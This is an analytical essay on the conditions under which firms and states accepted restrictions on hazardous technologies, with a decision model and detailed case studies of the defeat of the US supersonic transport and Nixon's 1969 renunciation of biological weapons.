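# Conditions under which beneficiaries of a hazardous technology accepted its restriction

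## What it means for a beneficiary to accept a restriction

Governments restrict hazardous technologies by banning products, capping output, licensing producers or signing treaties that give up a class of weapon. Nearly every restriction takes money or power from someone. A technology's beneficiaries are the firms, states and groups that gain from it and would lose something under a restriction, and they usually resist. They are few, they know their product better than outsiders do, and each has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists, while the people exposed to the hazard are many and each has little to gain from a fight. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, call this an Olsonian situation, after the economist Mancur Olson, and argue that the few losers will mobilise more effectively than the many winners.

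Some beneficiaries have nevertheless supported limits on their own products. Oye and Maxwell also describe the opposite case, which they call Stiglerian after George Stigler. As Carrigan and Coglianese recount in a chapter on his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler held that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Most firms facing a restriction would probably be neither ruined nor enriched by it, and their consent depends on the terms and on what they think will happen anyway.

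### Support, acquiescence, relinquishment, defeat

In active support, the beneficiary campaigns for the restriction. DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals called CFCs, came out for international limits on them in 1986. In acquiescence, which is weaker, the beneficiary stops fighting although it still could. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how European chemical producers reluctantly went along with limits on world CFC output, and only at levels that left room for some growth. In relinquishment, an owner that controls the technology and can simply give it up does so, as President Richard Nixon did with US biological weapons in 1969. In a defeat, the restriction passes although the main beneficiaries oppose it to the end. The US Senate cut off money for the supersonic transport, a planned faster-than-sound airliner, in 1971 over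 the objections of the companies building it.

A beneficiary accepts a restriction when it supports the restriction, or stops opposing it while still able to fight. This covers everything on this list except defeat, in which the restriction is imposed. Acceptance can be hard to tell from defeat from the outside. For example, a company that stops lobbying a week before a vote it is sure to lose has barely accepted the restriction, because it had little ability left to fight it.

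Public support for a restriction can also be misleading. In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) studied three decades of US climate politics and separated sincere support, where the policy serves the firm's economic interest, from strategic support, where the firm would prefer no policy but thinks it cannot avoid one. To tell them apart, they looked at what each firm owned and whether it took the same position everywhere. They classify Exelon, an electric utility with over 90 percent nuclear generation, as sincere because it expected to profit from the 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits, and it left the US Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to such rules. They classify BP and Shell as strategic because both endorsed a cap but stayed in an oil industry association that was working to undermine it. Both kinds of support count as acceptance,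 though Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to be less durable.

### A decision rule for a firm

A firm facing a possible restriction can fight it or help to write it. Let q be the chance that a restriction comes anyway, even if the firm fights. The expected profit from fighting is then

(1 − q) × present profit + q × profit under a rule written without the firm − cost of the fight

and the profit from cooperating is

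profit under a rule the firm helps to write + any side payment.

A side payment is money, market access or some other benefit given in return for consent. A firm accepts a restriction when cooperating is worth more to the firm than opposing the restriction.

Consider a hypothetical firm that earns $100 million a year. It would earn $20 million under a rule written without it and $60 million under a rule it helped to write. Fighting the restriction costs $5 million, and nobody offers a side payment. If the firm puts q, the chance that a rule passes despite its opposition, at 20 percent, fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 79, in millions of dollars. That is more than 60, so the firm opposes the restriction. Now suppose q rises to 70 percent, perhaps after an alarming discovery or an election, and nothing else changes, including the firm's product and its opinion of the science. Fighting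 is now worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 39, so the firm supports a restriction that will cost it $40 million a year. It breaks even when q is about 44 percent.

The example is based on the assumption that beneficiaries who help draft a rule get a milder one. Irving Shapiro, who ran DuPont from 1974, believed this. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, his company worked with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which made firms pay for testing new chemicals, and he later judged the result "a lot better" than what the industry would have got by opposing the law to the end.

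General Motors' changes of position on fuel economy were close to a public experiment with q. In 2011 the company backed the Obama administration's target of 54.5 miles per gallon. It later sided with the Trump administration's effort to relax the target, then supported the target again shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election. Its cars were among the least efficient on the market, so a strict target was never obviously in its interest, and Vormedal and Meckling attribute its later reversals largely to politics.

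*Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) develops this reasoning more carefully, modelling a polluter that bargains with a regulator under a threat of legislation. In the model with a single firm, some agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a higher probability of legislation generally means that the firm agrees to clean up more. So q affects how much a firm concedes as well as whether it concedes. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) sorts corporate strategies by whether the firm gains or loses under the policy and how much regulatory pressure it perceives. Perception matters because a firm acts on its own estimate of q, which may be badly wrong.

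The simple rule also treats q as fixed, but lobbying can change it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby determines the probability of a restriction. If the invented firm faces a q of 70 percent but can lower it to 30 percent by spending 15 on the fight instead of 5, fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 15 = 61. That is one more than cooperating, so the firm now fights. Firms can also lower q by making small concessions early. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1999), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show that voluntary restraint can deter political action when organising is costly for consumers. A firm may therefore accept a weak limit to avoid a stronger one.

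When several firms are involved, each would like the others to make the concessions that keep legislation away, and Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the most hostile firm essentially determines the outcome. That would help explain why it matters so much when a large producer breaks with the other firms and talks to the government on its own.

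### Where the conditions enter

Writers on these cases offer five main conditions for consent besides the threat of regulation: the technology is worth little to its owner, a leading firm changes sides, substitutes are available, the rule brings an advantage over rivals, or someone pays compensation. Each condition changes a different term, and the table applies them one at a time to the invented firm to give the value of q above which the firm would cooperate.

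| Condition | Term that changes | Invented change | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | – | – | 44% |
| Low value to the owner | Present profit | 100 falls to 70 | 10% |
| Substitutes | Profit under either version of the rule | 60 rises to 80, 20 rises to 40 | 25% |
| Advantage over rivals | Profit under a rule the firm helps to write | 60 rises to 110 | None needed |
| Compensation | Side payment | 0 rises to 10 | 31% |
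| A leading firm changes sides | q, for the firms still resisting | q rises | 44%, now easier to reach |

A substitute is another product or method that gives users the same service with less hazard. It helps a firm facing a restriction only if the firm can sell it. If a competitor sold it instead, the restriction would hurt the firm more.

An advantage over rivals is the only entry in the table that makes a threat unnecessary, because the firm earns more under the rule than without it. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, gives the example of Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider. Xcel and other local utilities opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard burdened its biggest competitors, older gas plants, far more than it burdened Xcel, and that Xcel was gaining market share. In 2007 it joined the campaign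 for a stricter standard. In Kennard's model, a rule raises every firm's costs, and a firm lobbies for it only if its rivals' costs rise much more than its own.

The leading firm's defection is an unusual item on the list because it cannot explain the leader's own decision, which has to come from one of the other terms. It may explain why other firms give up, since they then face a higher q with fewer allies.

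### When the beneficiary is a state

For a state, "profit" is mostly security relative to rivals. No legislature has authority over a great power, so the chance that somebody imposes a restriction on it is usually close to zero, and the threat that strongly influenced the firm's decision is largely absent. Instead, the state compares its security when both sides build the technology with its security when both hold back, allowing for the chance that its rival cheats.

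In another invented example, a state's security is worth 50 if it and its rival both build the technology, 70 if both refrain, and 10 if it refrains while its rival builds in secret. If c is the chance that the rival cheats, a treaty is worth 70 − 60c on average, so joining beats an open race only when c is below one third. Even then, the state may itself be tempted to cheat. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) object that both sides might be better off with a mutual halt, but each has reason to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to test whether this objection holds for a technology whose builder might lose control of it.

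Whether acceptance lasts depends on time as well as probability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two leading powers and finds that it lasts only while each can still respond to a secret advance by the other. The window for a response depends on how long the lagging country would need to catch up. In one example, that time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 months after two years, and it falls below the minimum needed to sustain the pause in the nineteenth month.

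Inspections can lower c, but they can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state, and that this tension is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Civilian uses also make agreement harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian applications, and that states do not want an arms limit to deprive them of the civilian ones. How much they would lose depends on separability, the extent to which the hazardous part of a technology can be removed while its useful service continues.

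The firm's other motives have rough counterparts in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the purposes for which states negotiate, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's handling of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Seeking advantage is the military counterpart of Xcel's motive. Vaynman's book on arms control between adversaries identifies another influence, which has no obvious place in the rule. It finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can lead to agreements because it makes governments less certain of what to expect from each other.

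### What a few cases can show

The decision rule can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Nobody observes q directly, so a historian who sees a firm accept a restriction can always suppose that q was high. Testing the conditions requires comparing cases, and there are few suitable cases to compare.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, is one of two broad surveys. In it, Maas looked for technologies that somebody delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. Elsewhere he has counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people remember, because failures of arms control are more memorable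 than machines nobody built. He finds that some owners thought the technology unworkable or too expensive, that bureaucratic infighting ended some programmes, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in a few cases.

Maas's broad selection includes cases where nobody gave anything up. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because no one had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a taste for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries seem a more likely explanation.

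The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test that is closer to the idea of a beneficiary. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, reports that the group had investigated three cases by 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It lists CFCs and several kinds of weapon only as plausible cases that the group has not examined.

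In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports them. He also finds that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, and that accidents shape opinion for decades. His largest doubt is about who was tempted to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect that sum, and he cannot say whether the temptation in the three cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. None of the three is a clear case of a producer consenting to limits on a profitable business. Italy's nuclear plants, for instance, closed after a referendum, which looks more like a defeat for the producer than consent.

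Both surveys start from technologies that somebody held back, without counting how many hazardous technologies escaped restriction, so they cannot show how often a given condition leads to consent. Even if substitutes were present in every success, they might also have been present in most of the failures. The successes may also be unusual in what was at stake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the usual precedents for halting a technology often involved modest short-term benefits.

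Conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them led a beneficiary to accept a restriction. By 2007 many US executives thought federal climate rules were close to inevitable, and Jim Rogers of Duke Energy, a utility that ran largely on coal, advised his peers to "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Vormedal and Meckling also report that companies like his wanted free emission permits in exchange for their support and feared a patchwork of state laws. Any of these reasons might have been enough for Duke. Likewise, Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty on CFCs. They may be right, but one success with all three present cannot establish that all three were necessary. That would require a similar case in which one of them was missing and the treaty failed.

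The order of events helps a little to show why a firm accepted a restriction. Xcel opposed the Colorado standard at first and changed sides only after operating under it and discovering the advantage. The advantage is therefore a credible cause of Xcel's support in 2007, but it could not have affected the 2004 vote. Internal documents, where they survive, help more because they record what a firm expected to earn, and how likely it thought a restriction was, before it decided.

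## Defeat without consent: the US supersonic transport, 1963 to 1971

The US Congress stopped the supersonic transport in March 1971, after three presidents had supported it. Boeing and the other main beneficiaries never agreed to give the plane up, so a technology can evidently be restricted without its beneficiaries' consent. This case was unusual, however, because the project could continue only while Congress funded it.

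### An airliner that companies would not finance

President John F. Kennedy announced plans for a US supersonic transport, or SST, on 5 June 1963. The day before, Pan American World Airways had ordered six Concordes, the supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing together. The Soviet Union was working on a similar plane, the Tu-144, and American officials feared that US manufacturers would lose the airliner market they dominated.

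Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development cost and limited the government's share to $750 million. The companies thought a quarter was too much. Two financial advisers recommended that the government pay 90 percent, and the Johnson administration agreed (Bell 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*). The commercial case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program" (Primack and von Hippel, *The Supersonic Transport*).

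Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, a titanium aircraft for about 300 passengers that would fly at almost three times the speed of sound. Its wings would pivot in flight, spreading out for take-off and folding back for high speed. The pivots and the structure around them proved so heavy that they left too little capacity for paying passengers, and Boeing gave up the swing-wing design in 1968. The fixed-wing plane that replaced it had a design weight of 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. Concorde and the Tu-144, smaller aluminium aircraft that relied on existing technology, had both flown by mid-1969.

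Airlines ordered 122 of the American planes, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. The orders were weak evidence of demand, since Pan Am and TWA had paid only $100,000 per aircraft to reserve their places in 1963. Bell describes some of the other airlines as lukewarm. Most had begun to make money on their ordinary jets only in 1962 and did not want a new plane to make those jets obsolete.

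The plane's firmest supporters were Boeing, General Electric (which was to build the engines), the trade unions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the two senators from Boeing's home state, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson. President Nixon joined them in September 1969, although two reviews he had commissioned were unfavourable. One, by a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. The White House kept it secret until August 1971. When Walter Hickel, the interior secretary, wrote that the plane might harm the balance of payments, the White House returned his letter with the offending paragraphs marked for deletion.

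Supporters were still campaigning for the plane in the last weeks. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, was its lead witness at Senate hearings in March 1971. Unions and companies jointly bought full-page newspaper advertisements. Their campaign cost $350,000, according to *Supersonic flight*, an editorial of 30 March 1971 in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. An aide to Magnuson later recalled that Magnuson and Jackson had telephoned every senator they thought they could influence.

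Boeing had little reason to bargain. Congress was deciding whether to pay for the plane at all, so Boeing could not win a milder rule by cooperating. It would earn nothing from a cancelled programme whether or not it had resisted, and nobody was offering a side payment for its consent. Fighting therefore made sense even when defeat was likely, as long as the campaign cost little compared with what the contract was worth.

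Supporters offered concessions that left the programme intact. In 1969 the transportation secretary, John Volpe, promised that the plane would not fly supersonically over the United States. By 1971 supporters were arguing that Congress was voting only on two prototypes, which could not damage the environment by themselves. Bell points out that this argument was weak because the same people promised that the government would recover its money through royalties on hundreds of aircraft.

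### What was known about the hazards, and when

Engineers knew about the sonic boom and the engine noise before Kennedy committed the government to the project. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosive bang. They hear it along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure a boom by the extra air pressure it produces, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 in cruise and 2 during acceleration, and likened a boom of 2.5 to "close range thunder or explosion". Heavier aircraft make stronger booms, and Boeing's enlarged design was expected to produce 2 in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

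In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms in Oklahoma City. Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014) reports that the agency did not ask the city's officials or residents first, but that a quarter of local jobs were in aircraft manufacturing and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Military jets produced about eight booms a day from February to July. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week. Bell counts 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage in total.

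Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned almost 3,000 residents three times during the tests. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reports that the share seriously annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent, while the share who thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from over 90 percent to 73 percent. The average boom grew from 1.13 to 1.60 pounds per square foot over the same period. Borsky attributes the growing annoyance mainly to these stronger booms, though he thinks continued exposure may have contributed. Complaints greatly understated the annoyance. Fewer than 5 percent of residents contacted the FAA's office, 70 percent did not know where to complain, and few thought it would help.

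Borsky emphasised the overwhelming majority who could accept the booms, and the FAA remained optimistic. Opponents could point to the quarter who could not, and they had the better argument. The test booms were weaker than those expected from Boeing's final design, none came at night, and the city's residents generally thought well of aviation. Among residents who considered the SST essential, local booms unavoidable and damage unlikely, 92 percent could accept the booms at the end of the tests, compared with 57 percent of those with the opposite beliefs.

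Airport noise received less attention until 1970. The FAA had chosen General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney while the designers were struggling to save weight. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He based this on the 17-decibel gap between the SST and the limit for new subsonic aircraft, a difference of about fifty times in sound energy. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists gave every senator maps showing how much of New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and other cities the noise would reach.

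Concern about the upper atmosphere developed last. In 1969 a panel in one of Nixon's reviews warned that water vapour from the exhaust might affect the weather. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 SSTs and Concordes could, over a period of years, raise the water content of the stratosphere by as much as 50 to 100 percent. He said this might warm the earth's surface, and that the vapour would destroy a fraction of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Train listed nitrogen oxides among the exhaust gases but attributed the ozone loss to the water. A summer study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supported his general concern, although Bell reports that it tended to discount the danger to ozone.

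Before Congress stopped the plane in March 1971, it had heard a warning that water vapour could harm ozone. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued that year that nitrogen oxides were the real threat, but his paper did not appear in *Science* until the summer, after the votes. Primack and von Hippel, writing a few years later, cite newer work suggesting that nitrogen oxides were a much more serious problem than people had thought in 1969, and water vapour perhaps a smaller one.

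### From one Swedish engineer to a Senate majority

In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it consisted largely of Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute and had been writing and speaking against supersonic airliners since 1960. One of his articles interested William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, who founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the Harvard biologist John Edsall in March 1967.

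Shurcliff ran the League from home in the evenings and addressed its newsletters with a machine he had built in his attic. The League grew to about 4,000 members and provided most of the money for the American campaign. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies, and he mailed another 10,000 to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

In the third phase, from 1970, the Coalition Against the SST brought the environmental groups together and added economists to the opposition. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on transport policy as a White House fellow, organised it with money from a wealthy schoolteacher. The Coalition and two Senate aides persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the plane. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their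 states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would receive.

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had been trying to cut the programme's funding since 1963. The table gives the main recorded vote counts. Most come from Bell, and the count for 24 March 1971 comes from American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*.

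| Date | Chamber | To cut or refuse the money | To keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | 31 | 58 |
| October 1967 | Senate | 19 | 54 |
| December 1969 | Senate | 22 | 58 |
| 27 May 1970 | House | 86 | 102 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 52 | 41 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | 174 | 213 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 217 | 203 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51 | 46 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58 | 37 |

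American Heritage gives the House vote of 18 March as 215 to 204. The House voted twice that day, first by a count in which members walked past tellers and then by roll call, so the two figures probably come from different votes. The teller vote used a new procedure that recorded each member's name. In earlier teller votes, members could support the plane without their constituents finding out, so some of the change in the House may have come from making votes public.

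The House refused to follow the Senate's vote of December 1970, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $210 million for the SST that year, down from the $290 million that Nixon had requested. Senate opponents then filibustered the budget of the entire Department of Transportation, and supporters twice failed to get the votes to end the debate. The department would have run out of money when that Congress expired in early January. As a compromise, Congress funded the department, including the SST, until the end of March and promised a separate vote on the plane.

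After the votes in March, the new Congress passed a stopgap spending law that extended the Department of Transportation's funding to the end of June but excluded the SST, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). Congress never passed a law against building supersonic airliners.

### Termination payments and job losses

The plane's supporters tried once more to revive it in May 1971. A bill before the House contained $85 million to close the programme down, but on 12 May the House voted to spend the money on continuing it. The Senate rejected the revival a week later by 58 to 37. It then voted 92 to 3 for termination payments of about $155 million to the manufacturers and to airlines that had invested (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971). The payments could not have bought anyone's consent, because the Senate approved them only after it had defeated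 the plane for the last time.

Supporters had claimed the programme would create 150,000 jobs, and some estimates reached 400,000. The economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future. A Boeing spokesman said in December 1970 that 4,800 jobs in Seattle depended on the SST. HistoryLink reports 7,500 layoffs after the programme was cancelled, which may include workers outside Seattle or in supporting roles.

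Much larger totals for job losses cover Boeing's wider slump. HistoryLink states that the company's employment fell by 60,000 in the year after the Senate's December vote, because airlines and the military were ordering fewer aircraft. The cause is right, but the timing looks wrong because, by Bell's figures, employment at Boeing's Seattle plants had already fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 by the end of 1970, when the SST was still funded. The 60,000 makes more sense as the loss over the whole slump, in which case the SST accounts for about one in eight of the jobs lost.

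Boeing was therefore defending a possible future business, while most of its current work lay elsewhere. American Heritage suggests that the programme might have survived if it had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake. Bell's survey of members of Congress partly supports this. Several members switched to supporting the plane because the government had already spent so much, and Representative William Whitehurst thought it foolish to stop four-fifths of the way. The economist Paul Samuelson had answered this argument at the 1971 hearings, saying that if wasting $800 million was a reason to continue, wasting $1.8 billion would be an even better one.

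### Environment or economics

Suisman regards the sonic boom as the key to the opponents' victory. Primack and von Hippel agree that the environment first made the SST a national issue, but they conclude that Congress withdrew its support "mainly on priorities grounds" and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics settled the matter. Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress in 1974 and concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic argument would have been enough alone.

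The most informative replies came from members who changed sides. Most who turned against the plane liked the idea of a supersonic airliner but objected to the cost or wanted other kinds of transport to come first. Some, including Senator Richard Schweiker and Representative James Hastings, cited the environment. People who lost the vote tended to blame environmentalists. These are recollections from three years later by the minority who replied, and a politician may prefer to remember a sober budgetary reason. Still, the replies fit Primack and von Hippel's account better than Suisman's.

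The timing favours environmental opposition over economics as the explanation for the SST's defeat. The plane's economics had looked poor since 1963, and critical documents from Nixon's reviews were public by the end of 1969, yet the Senate voted for the money by 58 to 22 that December. A year later it voted against it. Between the two votes, the first Earth Day took place in April 1970, and environmentalists made the SST an election issue in many states. Nixon's budget request also rose from $96 million to $290 million, while the war in Vietnam was straining federal finances. Most likely, environmental campaigning made members look closely at a programme they had routinely approved, and the economics then gave many of them a reason to reject it.

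The environmental and economic causes also overlapped. Train and Garwin testified about the atmosphere and noise before Congress's Joint Economic Committee, in hearings on government efficiency. Restrictions on the sonic boom left fewer routes on which the plane could fly at supersonic speed, and many of the FAA's market forecasts had assumed supersonic flight over land. Senator Hugh Scott told Bell that once supporters made concessions on the environment, "the economics of the situation deteriorated".

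### If a company had paid for it

The plane depended on public money, which helped its opponents because they needed to win only once to stop it, while its supporters had to secure new funding from both chambers repeatedly. The president could not save the plane with a veto, since a veto cannot create an appropriation.

The program had depended on federal money throughout the 1960s, and Congress had kept paying, so this dependence cannot by itself explain the defeat. Concorde depended on public money too. The British and French governments absorbed billions of dollars in development costs, and only their two state-owned airlines bought the plane. One likely reason the outcomes differed is that Congress could overrule the president on spending, while the British and French governments could normally count on their parliamentary majorities.

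If the project had depended on private funding, probably nobody would have built the American plane. The manufacturers had balked at paying a quarter of the cost, and the Garwin panel noted the lack of private enthusiasm. After the votes in March 1971, The Press wrote in its editorial that there was only a slim hope that private American and Japanese investors would rescue the project, but none did.

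But if Boeing had found the money, opponents would have needed a law against the plane. In 1963 Representative Roman Pucinski, whose district lay beside Chicago's main airport, had introduced a bill that would in effect have banned supersonic flight over the United States, but it died in committee. A president who wanted the plane could have vetoed such a law, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Opponents won about 52 percent of the votes cast in the House on 18 March 1971, and their best result in the Senate, in May, was 61 percent.

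They would probably have had fewer votes than that, because much of the coalition objected to the subsidy. Representative Clark MacGregor, who tried to cut the money in 1966 and 1967, thought the design was sound. Silvio Conte generally opposed government subsidies, and Peter Frelinghuysen wanted the plane to prove itself in the market. None of these objections applies to a company spending its own money. Opponents of a private SST would have had to rely on the sonic boom, the noise and the uncertain chemistry of the stratosphere. They would more likely have won limits on where it could fly, such as the FAA's 1972 ban on commercial booms over land, than an end to the aircraft.

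## Weapons of little use to their owner: the US renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms to infect people, animals or crops, and would destroy its stocks. No treaty required this, and no other country gave anything in return. The usual explanation is that the weapons had low private value, meaning that their owner either did not much want them or could replace them with something else it had. Even a weapon that could kill everyone in a city can have low private value, because it may add almost nothing to the security of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

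### A cheap programme with a weak constituency

The Army developed biological agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and tested them outdoors at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It held lethal agents such as anthrax, incapacitating agents meant to make people ill without killing many, and fungi that destroy crops. It also held toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises declassified papers that list 220 pounds of anthrax, 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating bacterial toxin.

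*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of a meeting at which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Nixon on the programme. Wheeler measured the stocks in "pounds, not tons" and said that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. He cannot have been counting the crop diseases, because biological agents decay and replacing the wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year, at a cost of $800,000, according to an October 1969 summary by the National Security Council staff. The Pentagon separately put its biological research budget at about $20 million, still a tiny fraction of a defence budget of roughly $80 billion.

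The Army Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for gas and germ warfare, was the programme's natural defender. But it had lost control of its laboratories and arsenals in a 1962 Army reorganisation, and nobody from the Corps attended the meeting where Nixon heard the arguments. Some of its veterans had great faith in the weapons. Wampler mentions a retired programme head who said in 1964 that the United States could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis, a debilitating fever, over the Soviet Union. Universities and companies held research contracts, but no industry depended on the programme.

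### A review that the Pentagon asked for

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or had to be killed near Dugway after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test. The Army at first denied responsibility. The press was also reporting on the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and on the Army's practice of dumping old gas munitions at sea. Nearly all of this concerned chemicals, but officials and journalists used one term, CBW, for both chemical and biological warfare, so anger about either kind of weapon threatened both.

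Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, headed the department that owned the weapons, and he expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, for a review by the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59. He asked the agencies to assess the foreign threat, the usefulness of the American weapons and the case for ratifying the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war.

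The Pentagon was slow to deliver its part, and Kissinger extended the deadline to October. Meanwhile, Laird told his staff to stop using the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare), according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Kissinger's review group also separated the two. At its meeting on 30 October, it told the drafters to sort eleven tangled issues into biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol (minutes released by the Nixon Library, 2019).

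Kissinger gave Nixon four options: keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, keep offensive and defensive research but no weapons, or keep only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured the last option. Laird wanted it, and the State Department's staff advised their secretary to back him. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had written to Kissinger on 22 October that the President's Science Advisory Committee had also recommended destroying the stocks.

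Kissinger also had advice from outside the government, from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), the two men renewed contact after a chance meeting at an airport. In September 1969, Meselson privately circulated a paper he had written on the Geneva Protocol. Wampler reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use. It is hard to say how much difference the paper and studies made, because Laird and the science advisers were already recommending the same thing.

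### The Joint Chiefs give way

The National Security Council met on 18 November. Wheeler argued that the weapons were cheap, that suffering a biological attack without being able to respond would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. He said Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days but would need two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. The Joint Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the stockpile and the option of producing more.

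After DuBridge and others had spoken, Wheeler retreated. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said, and asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. This is probably the best evidence that the weapons had little value to their owner, because the Joint Chiefs, unlike officials who wanted to be rid of an embarrassing programme, had a motive to exaggerate its usefulness. Two months later Kissinger recalled the Chiefs agreeing that nuclear weapons were preferable for strategic use, and no objection from their representative is recorded.

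The Joint Chiefs were arguing with a president who commanded them, but they could have taken their case to sympathetic members of Congress, so their retreat counts as acquiescence. Congress was becoming less friendly, though, so the armed forces faced some threat of an imposed restriction. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records a law, approved on 19 November 1969, that restricted the transport, testing and purchase of biological and lethal chemical agents.

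Six days after that law, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, even in retaliation, and confine its research to defence. His written order still allowed scientists to study offensive uses where they needed to do so to design defences.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise was that biological weapons were too slow and unreliable for war. An infected soldier can go on fighting until the disease develops. DuBridge estimated that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two, and said nobody knew how far an epidemic might spread. National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought incapacitating agents might help in a first strike on a poorly defended country that could not hit back, but most governments would have regarded such a strike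 as illegal.

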